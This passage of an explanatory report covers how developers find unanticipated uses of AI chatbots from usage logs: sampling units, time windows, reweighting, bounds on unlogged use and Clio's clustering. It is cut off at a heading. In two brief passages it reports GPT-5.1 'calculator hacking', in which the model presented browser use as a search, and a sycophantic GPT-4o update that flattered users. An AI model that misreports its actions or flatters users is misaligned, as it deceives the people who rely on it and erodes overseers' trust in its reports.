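# Discovering unanticipated deployment contexts of AI systems from usage data

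## What an unanticipated deployment context is and why testing misses it

Developers test AI systems before release with prepared questions and with red-teaming, in which people attack the system to provoke harmful answers. After release, people use the system in some ways that resemble nothing in the tests. An unanticipated deployment context is a situation of use that was absent, at release, from the developer's record of expected uses or from its tests. Developers can look for these situations in usage logs, which are records of real interactions with the system. The usual method is to take a large sample of conversations, have software group similar ones without predefined categories, and compare the groups with what the tests contained.

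In its report AI 800-4, the US standards agency NIST (2026) gave tracking unforeseen outputs as one reason to monitor AI systems after release. It described the methods and shared terminology for such monitoring as nascent, so the terms need to be used with some care.

### The parts of a deployment context

A deployment context is the situation in which somebody uses a system. It consists of the user, the task, the language, the tools the system can operate, the length of the interaction, and what is at stake if the answer is bad. Much of this list is older than chatbots. ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), an international standard on usability, defines a context of use as a "combination of users, goals and tasks, resources, and environment". The stakes come from *CIRCLE* (2026), a newer framework for evaluating AI in real settings, in which evaluators record the stakes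 for the people affected alongside the system's purpose and constraints. Language and length matter for chatbots in particular, and both are directly visible in a log.

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot, in English, to make an email to the landlord about a dripping tap more polite. The exchange is one message and one answer, the chatbot has no tools, and a clumsy email would do little harm. If only the stakes change, and the email replies to an eviction notice, a careless sentence could concede something in court, though the request may read almost the same. If only the tools change, and the chatbot can send mail from the tenant's account, a mistake goes out before anyone has read it. If the language is Tigrinya, a developer who checked only English and German has no evidence that the result is polite. If the conversation runs to sixty messages, the tenant may by then be asking whether to move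 out.

A workable rule is to count a change as a new context when passing a test in the old situation is no longer good evidence about the new one. If every difference counted, each conversation would be its own context. Applying the rule takes judgement, and two careful people will sometimes disagree.

### Three cases that are easy to confuse

A deployment context counts as unanticipated here if nobody at the developer foresaw it, or if people foresaw it but wrote no test for it. In both cases, the developer released the system without evidence about that use. A developer can find foreseen but untested contexts by comparing its list of expected uses with its list of tests. Unforeseen contexts appear in neither list, so finding them requires evidence from outside them.

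A new model behaviour in a familiar context is different from an unanticipated deployment context. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used a browser tool as a calculator and presented the action as a search. OpenAI reports that it would have caught this before release by replaying the openings of older conversations to the new model. Those openings came from conversations with an earlier model, so the situations already existed and it was the model that had changed. An analyst who grouped user requests would have seen nothing odd, because the requests were ordinary.

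Real incidents tend to mix the cases. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and it began withdrawing the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but no evaluation in the release process tracked it, so the behaviour was foreseen but untested. OpenAI also wrote that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier and which "wasn't a primary focus". OpenAI did test answers to questions about suicide and health, so its tests covered part of this context. The company may have failed to foresee the rest, or foreseen and neglected it, and only a written list of expected uses from before the release could settle which.

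### Why a suite chosen in advance misses contexts

The people who write or choose tests before release can pick only from the situations they think of. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, the paper that introduced Anthropic's system for summarising and clustering conversations, observe that benchmarks and red-teaming "can only test for issues we think to look for". Adding more tests from the same people helps less than their number suggests, because people writing a second thousand prompts about email are still limited to the situations they can imagine.

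The way test prompts are selected causes a separate problem. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, point out that test prompts are often handcrafted or adversarial, chosen because they are likely to make models fail. The team, at OpenAI, examined one of the company's standard test sets, which consists of real user prompts that had led models to misbehave. They looked at kinds of misbehaviour whose rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. For these, the test set predicted the direction of change correctly 54% of the time, about the same as chance. A uniform sample of ordinary conversation openings, answered by the new model, predicted it correctly 92% of the time for the same categories.

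The comparison uses OpenAI's own graders and consumer traffic, and it measures the rates of known misbehaviours, not missed contexts. It is still informative because the prompts in the weaker set were also real, so the most likely reason for that set's weakness is how people selected them.

Developers still need hand-picked tests for rare behaviours, even though these tests miss ordinary uses that nobody thought of. OpenAI says that its replay method cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur less often than about once in 200,000 messages, so a developer worried about a rare catastrophe has to write a test for it.

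The problem is worse for general-purpose systems, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as able to perform a variety of tasks instead of being specialised for one function. By contrast, *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes a narrow tool that a rail operator with 1,000 employees wants for ranking applicants for one job, rail operations controller. The tool is meant to rank applicants before the interview and support the staff who screen them. A team could list the expected contexts for this tool on a page, but would still have to allow for staff who rely too much on the ranking.

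For a general chatbot, the number of possible contexts grows multiplicatively with the options for each part. With invented but modest numbers, 5 kinds of user, 200 tasks, 20 languages, 4 sets of tools, 3 lengths and 3 levels of stakes make 720,000 combinations. Testing each with ten prompts would take 7.2 million prompts. Observed use is also spread widely. Tamkin and colleagues studied a random sample of one million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. They found that the largest category, web and mobile development, held only a little over 10% of conversations, and that the broad categories contained thousands of narrower groups.

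People also use AI systems for their own purposes. In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) use the term "user entropy" for the unpredictable ways in which people phrase their needs, act on outputs and repurpose tools, and they criticize evaluators for reducing all of it to a single "use case". Their white paper was written for a forum that proposes to measure this variation, so it argues for the point more than it demonstrates it. The Claude.ai figures are better evidence that the variation exists.

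Developers don't have to test all 720,000 combinations, because some occur more often than others. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) contrasts ordinary software testing, which typically aims to cover the space of inputs and outputs evenly, with AI testing, which aims to cover what people will actually do with the system. Coverage is the share of real use that falls in contexts represented in pre-deployment testing. If a developer's tests represent only 40 contexts, but those account for 85% of conversations, coverage is 85%, and at a million conversations a day, 150,000 fall outside it. Coverage counts every conversation equally, so a small uncovered share can still include the eviction notices. Measuring coverage requires comparing real conversations with the tests, and before release there may be no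 real conversations to compare.

### Unknown unknowns

Machine learning researchers had a name for a related problem, the "unknown unknown", before chatbots became common. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, studied classifiers, programs that assign each item to one of a fixed set of classes and attach a confidence score. An error made with low confidence is a known unknown, and one made with high confidence is an unknown unknown. In their example, a classifier is trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour alone separates the two classes in that training data, so the classifier may rely on colour, and it will then label a white dog a cat with high confidence.

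To search for such errors, they divide the items that the classifier confidently placed in one critical class into partitions with similar features and confidence scores. An oracle, in practice a person who knows the right answer, then checks items one at a time within a fixed budget. Each check scores a point if the label was wrong, minus a penalty for using the oracle. The algorithm first selects one item from every partition, then favours partitions where checks have scored well, with a bonus for those it has sampled little.

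Discovery from usage logs differs from the classifier method at nearly every step. The classifier method looks directly for errors, so it needs a definition of error before it can start. A request to make an email polite has no single correct label, so the analyst has no confident errors to look for and no simple oracle to consult. The analyst instead finds a kind of use, and must then check separately whether the system handles it well.

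Both approaches, though, share an assumption that is their weak point. Lakkaraju and colleagues assume that unknown unknowns cluster together and that the available features are good enough to tell the clusters apart. They note that without such features, no algorithm would do better than blind search. Likewise, if nothing in the text of the logs distinguishes a lawyer from a frightened tenant, no grouping of that text will separate them.

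The phrase has since taken on a broader meaning. Tamkin and colleagues apply it to risks or applications that a model's provider did not anticipate, which is close to what unanticipated context means here. Li and colleagues apply it to failure modes that have not yet appeared in testing. They count a test session only if its output contains a kind of failure not seen before, so they would count a new kind of failure in even the most familiar coding task but not a harmless new use.

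### Embeddings and clusters

Sorting conversations without fixed categories depends on a way to measure how alike two texts are. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, produced by a program trained so that texts of similar meaning get similar lists. Real embeddings run to hundreds of numbers or more. Two are enough to show the idea, with values invented for six requests:

| Request | First number | Second number |
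|---|---|---|
| Fix the error in this Python script | 9 | 1 |
| Why does my loop never stop? | 8 | 2 |
| Write a formula that adds up column B | 7 | 2 |
| What does it mean to dream of falling? | 1 | 9 |
| I dreamt that my teeth fell out. Why? | 2 | 8 |
| My late father keeps appearing in my dreams | 2 | 7 |

Each pair can be treated as a point on a map. A cluster is a group of points that lie close together, and k-means is a common algorithm for finding a chosen number, k, of them. Suppose k is 2 and the starting centres are a poor choice, the Python request and the loop request. The algorithm assigns each request to the nearer centre, which leaves the Python request alone and puts the other five in the loop request's group. It then moves each centre to the average of its group, so the first stays at (9, 1) and the second moves to (4, 5.6). On the next pass, the loop request and the spreadsheet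 formula request are nearer to the first centre, so the algorithm reassigns them to the Python request's group. The centres move to about (8, 1.7) and (1.7, 8), after which nothing changes. The final clusters are three requests about code and formulas and three about dreams.

A language model can read a few requests from the cluster and label it "dreams", even though nobody supplied that category beforehand. Clio does roughly this with conversations. If the developer had tested coding questions but nothing about dreams, the tests would cover half of the six requests in this sample.

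The last request shows the limits of clustering by task. It is grouped with the other dream requests because its subject is similar, but the person who wrote it may be grieving, which would make the stakes higher than in an idle question about a dream of falling. A cluster of similar tasks can point to a deployment context but seldom describes all of it, and identifying the user, the tools and the stakes takes separate evidence.

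### The record has to come first

Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the post that announced the system, mentions dream interpretation, disaster preparedness and crossword hints as uses that were "perhaps surprising". Surprise is a reasonable reason to look closer at a use, but a poor measure of whether it was unanticipated. The post does not list expected uses for comparison, so a reader cannot tell whether these were unanticipated or just entertaining. Hindsight adds to the problem, since almost any use looks obvious once it appears as a labelled cluster.

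Whether a context is "unanticipated" therefore depends on a written record, which must exist before the search begins. Holmes and colleagues describe a suitable document, the Context Brief, which sets out intended and likely contexts of use, constraints, and open uncertainties. They wrote it for organisations that adopt AI tools, but a developer can keep the same kind of list. One entry might read "adult customers, rewriting everyday correspondence, English and German, no tools, fewer than ten messages, low stakes". Next to each entry, the developer names the test set that represents that use, or leaves a blank if the context was foreseen but not tested.

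Williams and colleagues do something similar for behaviours. They freeze their list of misbehaviours before release, then check whether auditing has found an important class that was missing from it. For a list of contexts, the wording matters as much as the date. An entry as broad as "general writing help" would make the eviction letter and nearly everything else count as anticipated, while very narrow entries would make every small variation count as a discovery. Whoever writes the list still chooses how broad to make each entry, but describing entries with the six parts lets others see and dispute that choice.

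Once the record is fixed, the analyst chooses logs and notes whose use they leave out, groups the conversations, and looks for groups that the tests did not represent. The analyst then checks that each group describes what users really did, though privacy protections hide some of the evidence, and estimates how much use the sample does not show. Contexts that pass these checks become tests for the next model.

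## Choosing usage logs and accounting for what they leave out

An analyst can discover a context only from conversations that were stored and that the analyst is allowed to study. Every source leaves some people out, and those people may be the ones who use the system in unexpected ways. The analyst therefore needs to write down who is in the sample, who is missing and what each record contains before grouping the conversations.

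### What the available sources contain

A developer's own logs are the natural first choice because they come from the product under study, but published studies use only part of the traffic. Tamkin and colleagues analyzed a million Claude.ai conversations from people on the Free and Pro plans. They left out Anthropic's business plans and the API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. They also left out certain organisations with zero-retention agreements, which restrict the storage of their data. Anthropic ran Clio on some API traffic for safety investigations, but only a small number of authorised staff could see the results, so the company may know of contexts that its publications omit.

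*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. The sample covers only consumer plans and excludes users who had opted out of sharing messages for model training, users who said they were under 18, people who were not logged in, deleted conversations, and accounts that were deactivated or banned.

Most of these filters protect privacy or respect a user's choice, but they also remove some of the conversations most likely to reveal an unanticipated context. The stakes are high for a fourteen-year-old asking about a crash diet and for somebody who deletes a conversation about a violent partner. The researchers could not see the deleted conversation, and they could see the fourteen-year-old's only if the child had lied about their age. Banned accounts presumably contained much of the misuse.

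Logs also contain little about the user beyond the text, the time and some account details, and they seldom include the user's job. To relate use to occupation, Chatterji and colleagues relied on a vendor that matched about 130,000 users to publicly available employment data. The matching took place in a secure environment that released results only for groups of at least 100 people.

Outside researchers rarely get access to a developer's logs, so many work with public datasets. WildChat contains conversations from users who were given free access to a chatbot and agreed to the release of what they wrote and received. LMSYS-Chat-1M, published in 2023, came from a website where visitors could try and compare language models. Anyone can read the conversations in both datasets and check an analyst's grouping against the text.

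Panels let researchers get chat histories directly from users instead of from the developer. For Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, 73,852 people in the United States shared their ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. The main published figures cover 65,689 adults and 3.4 million conversations. The researchers know something about each member, so they can make comparisons that would be difficult with logs alone. Among parents, for example, mothers asked about a child's health 2.6 times as often as fathers. But the members volunteered, and people with something to hide would presumably decline.

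| Source | Who is in it | Who is missing | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai sample (Tamkin and colleagues) | Free and Pro users, October 2024 | Business, API and zero-retention customers | Whole conversations up to the moment of sampling |
| ChatGPT sample (Chatterji and colleagues) | Logged-in users of consumer plans, May 2024 to June 2025 | Business plans, declared minors, training opt-outs, deleted and banned material | One message per conversation, with up to ten earlier messages |
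| WildChat | People who accepted free access and agreed to publication | Everybody who used a chatbot elsewhere | Full text, open to the public |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors to a site for trying out models | Everybody who used a chatbot elsewhere | Full text, open to the public |
| US panel (Rutgers University) | Volunteers in one country, July 2025 to June 2026 | Other countries, other chatbots, people unwilling to share | A year of conversations, with personal characteristics |

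The choice of source changes which uses look common. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on Claude.ai conversations and on the public datasets WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. On Claude.ai, web and mobile development was the largest category, and the writing, research and education categories each held between 6% and 10% of conversations. WildChat had many requests for prompts to use with the image generator Midjourney, and these made up most of a category about digital content and marketing. LMSYS-Chat-1M had a larger proportion of attempts to test what the models could do and what they would refuse, including a large cluster of requests for extreme sexual, hateful and abusive content. Coding was common in all three sources and made up 15% to 25% of conversations in the public datasets.

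How users were recruited probably explains much of this. A site for comparing models attracts people who want to see what the models will do, and their prompts are poor evidence of how an accountant uses a chatbot for routine work. An analyst who treated WildChat as a stand-in for Claude.ai might have put Midjourney prompts near the top of a list of untested contexts. Whether WildChat still predicts how a model behaves in production is a separate question.

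Public datasets also become outdated as the people using AI change. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) examines OpenAI Signals, a monthly data series on consumer use of ChatGPT. Users with typically feminine first names sent 42.2% of messages in July 2024 and 51.8% in September 2026. The share from people aged 65 and older rose from 0.9% to 2.7% over the same period. WildChat's conversations date from 2023 and 2024, so they largely predate these changes.

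### Messages, conversations or people

A random sample needs a unit, and the unit decides whose use dominates. Suppose that a chatbot has 1,000 users in a month, who hold 10,000 conversations and send 100,000 messages. Ten users write long stories with it, and each of them holds 20 conversations of 50 messages, which makes 200 conversations and 10,000 messages in all. Another 300 users each ask one question about a medicine and stop after four messages. With these invented numbers, the two contexts look like this:

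| Context | Share of users | Share of conversations | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long stories | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| Medicine questions | 30% | 3% | 1.2% |

Stories are about eight times as common as medicine questions in a sample of messages, but medicine questions are thirty times as common in a count of users. Both results are correct. A developer concerned with how much text the model produces in a context would count messages. The number of people matters more if a single wrong answer about a dose could hurt someone.

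The conversation is usually the best unit for discovering contexts, because a deployment context describes a whole interaction rather than a single line of it. It also helps to count the users in each group, since three very active people can produce a group that looks like a widespread need. To limit the influence of such users, Chatterji and colleagues drew one of their samples by user, with no more than six messages from each person.

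Some procedures combine sampling by output with sampling by conversation. For part of their work, Tamkin and colleagues sampled Claude's outputs at random and then kept only the most recent sampled output from each conversation. Each conversation appears at most once, but those with more outputs are more likely to be included. If the sampling rate is f and a conversation contains n outputs, its chance of inclusion is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. At a rate of 1%, a conversation with 20 outputs has an 18.2% chance and one with two outputs has a 2.0% chance, so the longer conversation is about nine times as likely to appear. At a rate of 10%, the chances are 87.8% and 19%, so the longer conversation is less than five times as likely to appear. The team used this procedure to compare languages but sampled conversations directly for its overall picture of Claude.ai, so the shares from the two analyses are not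 strictly comparable.

The same procedure also cuts the transcript off at the sampled output. Suppose a tenant starts a chat by asking for help with a polite email, and at message fifty begins to discuss leaving the flat. If the sampled output is the tenth, the analyst sees only the discussion of the email.

In the Rutgers panel, health was the main subject of 10.2% of conversations, yet 49% of people had at least one conversation with health as its main or a secondary subject. The gap comes partly from counting people instead of conversations and partly from the looser definition in the second figure. In another of the project's analyses, which applied a classifier to every conversation and counted emotional support as health, the share of conversations rose to 22%. A percentage is therefore of little use for comparing sources unless its unit and definition are given.

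### The time window

The share of users who show a given use depends heavily on the length of the observation period. The Rutgers figure covers panel members who asked about their health at any time in twelve months. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports shares of users who were active in the seven days before the start of each month. Someone who asks a chatbot about health once a year would count towards a yearly figure but has only about a 1 in 52 chance of asking in any given week.

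The season and the time of day matter for every unit. According to Rutgers University, questions about schoolwork climb in late August, dip at Thanksgiving, fall by half over the winter break and fade again in summer. Work questions peak in the middle of the morning, at about one conversation in nine, and health questions peak around 5 and 6 am, at about one in eight. An analyst who sampled only office hours, perhaps because a server stored those hours more reliably, would underestimate how often people ask about their health.

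The million conversations used to describe general use of Claude.ai came from October 17 to 24, 2024. Eight days of conversations are enough to find the common tasks, but not to show how people use the system at the tax deadline or during exams, unless one of these falls within those dates somewhere.

New features also change how people use AI. Chatterji and colleagues saw a large spike in image and other media requests in April 2025, after OpenAI gave ChatGPT new image-generation abilities, and use then settled above its earlier level. Work use also seems to be spreading out. Search Engine Journal reports from OpenAI's data that, across 74 countries, the ten most common work activities made up an average of 56.0% of a country's classified work messages in early 2025 and 51.1% in the third quarter of 2026. If that continues, an old sample, however large, will understate the variety of contexts.

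Sampling several short windows across a year, plus one after each major product change, is better than sampling one long block. ChatGPT's daily consumer messages grew from 451 million in June 2024 to 2,627 million in June 2025, so if an analyst samples the same number of messages from each month, a message from June 2024 is nearly six times as likely to be sampled as one from June 2025. This isn't a problem if the analyst reports each month separately, as OpenAI does in Signals, but it makes older usage patterns look more common than they are in a pooled total.

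### Two figures for the same month

OpenAI has published two series with different figures for how often people use ChatGPT to look things up. Chatterji and colleagues report that information seeking, a category for facts, products and recipes, rose from 14% of use in July 2024 to 24% a year later. Search Engine Journal finds a much smaller rise in version 3.0 of Signals, released on October 26, 2026, from 16.7% in July 2024 to 18.3% in June 2025, the last month of the study.

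The 2025 study and Signals apparently use the same classifier prompts. OpenAI prints the prompts in the documentation of version 1.0 and describes them as those of the 2025 study, and Rijo quotes the same statement from version 3.0. The study and the first version of Signals both used gpt-5-mini to apply them.

The sampling unit does differ. Chatterji and colleagues drew conversations uniformly and then took one message from each, so a conversation of three messages counted as much as one of sixty. They call the results shares of messages, and they weighted each day to match its total volume, but a daily weight doesn't give long conversations back their influence within the day. In OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, a page that accompanied an earlier version of Signals, the company explains that it samples uniformly over messages instead, "resulting in some variations in reported shares".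 (The same page also speaks of drawing 100,000 conversations a month, which is loose wording at best.)

A short calculation shows how much this could explain. Suppose that each conversation stays on one topic. Let c be the share of conversations that seek information, and let r be their average length divided by the average length of all the others. Then

share of messages = (c × r) / (c × r + 1 − c).

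For June 2025, c is 24% and the share of messages is 18.3%, which requires r to be about 0.71. Information-seeking conversations would then have to be about 29% shorter than the rest, which is plausible, since many people look up a fact and leave. But for July 2024, c is 14% and the share of messages is 16.7%, which requires r to be about 1.23, so information-seeking conversations would have to be about 23% longer than the rest.

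Sampling can therefore explain the whole gap at either date alone. For it to explain both gaps, information-seeking conversations must have gone from longer than average to clearly shorter within a year. This may have happened if people who once had long discussions to find something out began to use ChatGPT for quick lookups. Writing conversations would have had to change in the opposite direction, from about 8% shorter than other conversations to 10% longer, because writing's share fell from 36% to 24% in the study and from 34.1% to 25.7% in Signals. Average conversation lengths by topic at the two dates would show whether these changes occurred.

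Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. With a million messages a month, the standard error of an 18% share is about 0.04 percentage points, and the study's samples were large enough to keep its error to a fraction of a point. OpenAI adds random noise to the Signals figures for privacy, but by a rough calculation from the settings in version 1.0, the noise amounts to at most a few dozen messages in 100,000. The study averaged over 28 days instead of a calendar month, but this makes little difference because the share rose by less than a point a month.

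The study and Signals may still differ in whom they include. The study excluded people who gave an age under 18, whereas OpenAI says that Signals covers accounts with a declared age of at least 18, which would also exclude accounts with no declared age. People may also have deleted accounts between the two extractions. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI does not explain the discrepancy in the announcement of version 3.0 or in its documentation. Until it does, an analyst can say that looking things up became more common during that year, but not whether it rose by ten points or by less than two.

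### Use that no published study sees

These studies leave out some of the most consequential use, and business customers are the largest obvious group missing. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) warns that the series "likely underrepresents business and technical use cases", because it excludes enterprise plans and Codex, the company's coding agent. It doesn't estimate the size of that gap. OpenAI publishes another series on organisations, but shares from the two samples can't be combined without knowing how much total use each sample represents.

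Usage by API customers is harder to see. According to OpenAI's help page, OpenAI receives their data for improving its models only if the owner of an organisation's account opts in. It uses this data to identify usage patterns and inform future evaluations. Accounts with zero data retention cannot opt in, so the organisations with the strictest confidentiality rules, presumably including hospitals and law firms, are among the least likely to appear in the data. An API customer may also run a product with thousands of its own users, whom the AI developer never deals with directly.

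Programming gives some idea of how large such gaps can be. Chatterji and colleagues found that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages were about computer programming, and they compare this with the 33% of work-related Claude conversations reported in a 2025 analysis. The Claude figure covers only work and a different set of users, so the true difference is smaller, but a developer who knew only the ChatGPT logs would have a poor idea of how people write code with AI.

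Technical help, which includes programming, mathematics and data analysis, fell from 12% of use in those logs in July 2024 to around 5% a year later. But total use grew so fast that technical use of the chatbot itself probably more than doubled, from about 54 million messages a day (12% of the volume in mid-2024) to about 131 million (5% of the volume in mid-2025). Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programming may have moved to the API and to coding agents, which their data leave out. Some of it may well have, but the falling share is weak evidence of that.

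When people run openly released models on their own computers, the developer gets no usage logs. Download counts are a poor measure of this use, since one copy may sit unused while another serves a whole clinic. There is no sound basis for estimating what fraction of AI use happens this way. Some of these users are hobbyists, but others want privacy, and they are likely to have unusual and sensitive reasons for using a model.

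Others use the ordinary services but keep their messages out of the usage data by opting out of training, deleting what they wrote, or staying logged out. Chatterji and colleagues say that logged-out users were a minority of ChatGPT's users during the period they studied, but don't give a percentage. Their data includes messages from these users only from March 2025. A panel can reach some of the people who opted out, since those who refuse to share with a company may still agree to share with a university, but it can't reach people who refuse both.

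Finally, usage logs don't record what people do after a conversation ends. Tamkin and colleagues list this among the limits that no improvement to Clio would remove. In the Rutgers project, only 0.22% of conversations about politics contained a request for evidence, and in 0.36% the user introduced a source from elsewhere. These figures measure checking only inside the conversation. A person who reads an answer and then checks it in a newspaper leaves no trace in the log, so the rate of checking outside the conversation could be far higher. Logs can also leave out what was at stake for the user. For example, a log may contain the request for a polite reply to an eviction notice but not the hearing three weeks later.

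### Reweighting a skewed sample

If a sample has too many users of one kind, the analyst can correct the mix by giving some conversations more weight than others. Suppose a context makes up 1% of casual use and 6% of professional use. A sample of 10,000 conversations that is 80% casual would contain 80 casual and 120 professional conversations in this context, for a raw share of 2.0%.

Now suppose that the whole population of conversations is half casual and half professional. Each group gets a weight equal to its share of the population divided by its share of the sample:

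- casual: 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625
- professional: 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5

The 80 casual conversations now count as 50 and the 120 professional ones as 300, for a total of 350 out of 10,000, or 3.5%. The raw sample understated the context's share by more than two fifths.

This correction reduces precision somewhat, because a few conversations now have much of the total weight. A common approximation of the effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, which here is 6,400. The 10,000 conversations are therefore about as informative as 6,400 from a sample with the right mix, and the loss of precision matters most for contexts that were already rare.

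The analyst also needs a source for the population mix. Surveys usually count people, but these weights should be shares of conversations, and professionals may hold many more conversations each. If half of a chatbot's users are professionals and each holds three times as many conversations as a casual user, professional use is 75% of conversations, and the corrected share would be 4.75%.

More seriously, the method assumes that the professionals in the logs resemble those outside them. A freelancer on a consumer plan may do quite different work from an employee whose company pays for a business plan. Suppose half of all professional use happens on business plans, outside the logs, and the context makes up 10% of that business-plan use instead of 6%. The context then averages 8% of professional use, and its true share of all use is 4.5%. The missing percentage point can't be calculated from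 the logged conversations alone.

Reweighting fails if the logs contain no professional use, because the weight for professionals would be 0.5 divided by zero and there would be no conversations to apply it to. Casual use contributes 0.5 percentage points and professional use contributes half of an unknown rate, so the true share could be anywhere from 0.5% to 50.5%. Some analysts assume that the missing group has the same rates as the nearest group they can observe, which may be sensible but means guessing about the people whose contexts they set out to discover.

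Published weights may also correct for something other than the mix of users. OpenAI weights the messages in Signals so that each day of the month has its proper share, and says the effect is minor, with no weight above 1.5. This corrects for changes in how the company stored messages, but not for the absence of business customers.

### Putting bounds on the unlogged part

When reweighting is impossible, an analyst can still calculate the lowest and highest share of all use that a context could have. Suppose the logs record 60% of all use, and a context makes up 2% of the logged part. The logged part contributes 0.6 × 2% = 1.2 percentage points to the context's true share. The other 40% of use adds between 0 points, if none of it belongs to the context, and 40 points, if all of it does. The true share therefore lies between 1.2% and 41.2%.

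That range is correct but rarely useful. Collecting more logs of the same kind, even going from ten thousand conversations to ten million, would leave it 40 percentage points wide, because its width equals the unlogged fraction.

To narrow the range, the analyst has to assume something about use that nobody has seen. One option is to assume that the context is at most five times as common in unlogged use as in logged use. Unlogged use would then contain at most 10% of such conversations and contribute at most 4 points, so the top of the range drops from 41.2% to 5.2%. The result depends on the chosen factor:

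| Unlogged share is at most | Highest possible true share |
|---|---|
| equal to the logged share | 2.0% |
| 2 times the logged share | 2.8% |
| 5 times the logged share | 5.2% |
| 10 times the logged share | 9.2% |
| anything | 41.2% |

A factor of five isn't always enough. In the reweighting example, the context was six times as common in professional use as in casual use. The two figures for programming, 4.2% of ChatGPT messages and 33% of work-related conversations with Claude, differ by a factor of almost eight, although they don't measure quite the same thing. An analyst should therefore justify the factor for each context separately. Contract review may be many times more common on business accounts than on personal ones, while dream interpretation probably isn't much more common.

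The 60% is usually also a guess, so it makes sense to vary it. If logs record only half of all use, the range without assumptions is 1.0% to 51.0%, and assuming the factor of five lowers the upper limit to 6.0%. If they record 70%, the range is 1.4% to 31.4%, and the factor of five lowers the upper limit to 4.4%.

Under this assumption, an analyst would conclude that a context absent from the logs is absent everywhere, because its logged share is zero and five times zero is zero. A search for unanticipated contexts must not take that for granted. From the logs alone, the analyst can conclude only that such a context's share is between zero and 40%, plus a small allowance for chance in the logged sample. Narrowing that range requires evidence from outside the logs.

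### What surveys, interviews and incident reports add

A survey can reach people who leave no logs. Rethink Priorities' *Estimating the usage and utility of LLMs in the US general public* surveyed 1,370 US adults in November 2024 and adjusted the answers to represent the country. Such a sample can include people who use a chatbot through an employer, run a model at home or have stopped using AI. Researchers can also ask respondents about their jobs and what they did with an answer after the chat ended.

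Surveys can supply the population mix needed for reweighting if they measure how often people use a system, not only whether they do. They are weaker at finding new contexts because a multiple-choice question, like a pre-deployment test, can cover only the uses its author thought of. An open question avoids this, but a use shared by one adult in a thousand would appear only once or twice in a survey of 1,370 people. Chatterji and colleagues also give reasons to expect bias when people report their own use of AI, and embarrassment may be one of them.

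Interviews reach fewer people but reveal more about each one. Rethink Priorities accompanied its survey with in-depth interviews of heavy users, reported in a separate part of the same series. An interviewee can explain that the "short stories" in their history were rehearsals for a difficult conversation with a parent, which no grouping of the text would have revealed. Interviews with a dozen nurses or paralegals could also uncover contexts from workplaces whose logs outsiders aren't allowed to read. Interviews show that a use exists and what is at stake in it, but they give almost no information about how common it is.

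Public posts have the same limitation. A 2025 ranking by Zao-Sanders, compiled from online articles and sites such as Reddit and Quora, put therapy and companionship first among the uses of generative AI. Chatterji and colleagues found that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, and they think the ranking drew on an unrepresentative collection. They are probably right, since people post about striking uses and seldom about routine ones such as fixing a spreadsheet. But the posts were still good evidence that some people use chatbots for therapy.

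Incident reports come after something has gone wrong, but a single well-documented one can reveal the rare but consequential patterns, such as a single case of extreme misuse, that Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge Clio is not useful for finding. Suppose a clinic's staff use a chatbot to translate discharge instructions through a zero-retention account. The developer has no logs of this use, and a survey probably wouldn't reach anyone who works there. If a patient takes the wrong dose and the clinic reports the error, the developer learns about the user, the task, the language and the stakes. It still doesn't know how many other clinics do the same without mishap, so it adds the context to its list for testing and records the prevalence as unknown.

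## Grouping conversations into labelled clusters

After the sample is chosen, the analyst groups the conversations and gives each group a label short enough to compare with a list of tests. Tamkin and colleagues published Clio's prompts and most of its settings, so outsiders can follow a run from the transcripts to the finished map.

### From transcripts to clusters

Clio starts by converting every transcript to a standard format. The analyst can then have a language model screen the sample with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a conversation relates to a US election, and keep only the matches. Screening suits a targeted investigation, but in a search for unanticipated contexts it would discard whatever the analyst hadn't thought to ask about.

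Clio next extracts facets, each of which is one attribute of a conversation. A short program can extract some facets, such as the number of turns. For facets that require reading the conversation, Clio gives a language model the transcript and a question. In 2024 this model was Claude 3 Haiku, which was small and cheap. The question for the request facet is "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" The model must answer in English in at most two sentences and leave out names and other personal details. Clio also supplies the first words of the answer, so the summaries all have the same form and differ mainly in content.

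A separate program then embeds each summary as a list of 768 numbers. It never receives the conversation itself, so a detail that the summary omits can't affect the grouping. Clio groups these embeddings with k-means, which tries to make the following total as small as possible:

J = Σ (over clusters j = 1 to k) Σ (over conversations i in Cⱼ) ‖xᵢ − μⱼ‖²

Here k is the number of clusters, Cⱼ is the set of conversations in cluster j, xᵢ is the embedding of conversation i, and μⱼ is the centre of cluster j, the average of its embeddings. ‖xᵢ − μⱼ‖² is the squared distance between a conversation's embedding and the centre of its cluster, which is the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding numbers. Each round of reassigning conversations and moving centres lowers J or leaves it unchanged. The algorithm can still stop at a grouping that isn't the best one, so analysts usually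 run it from several starting points.

### Labels and levels

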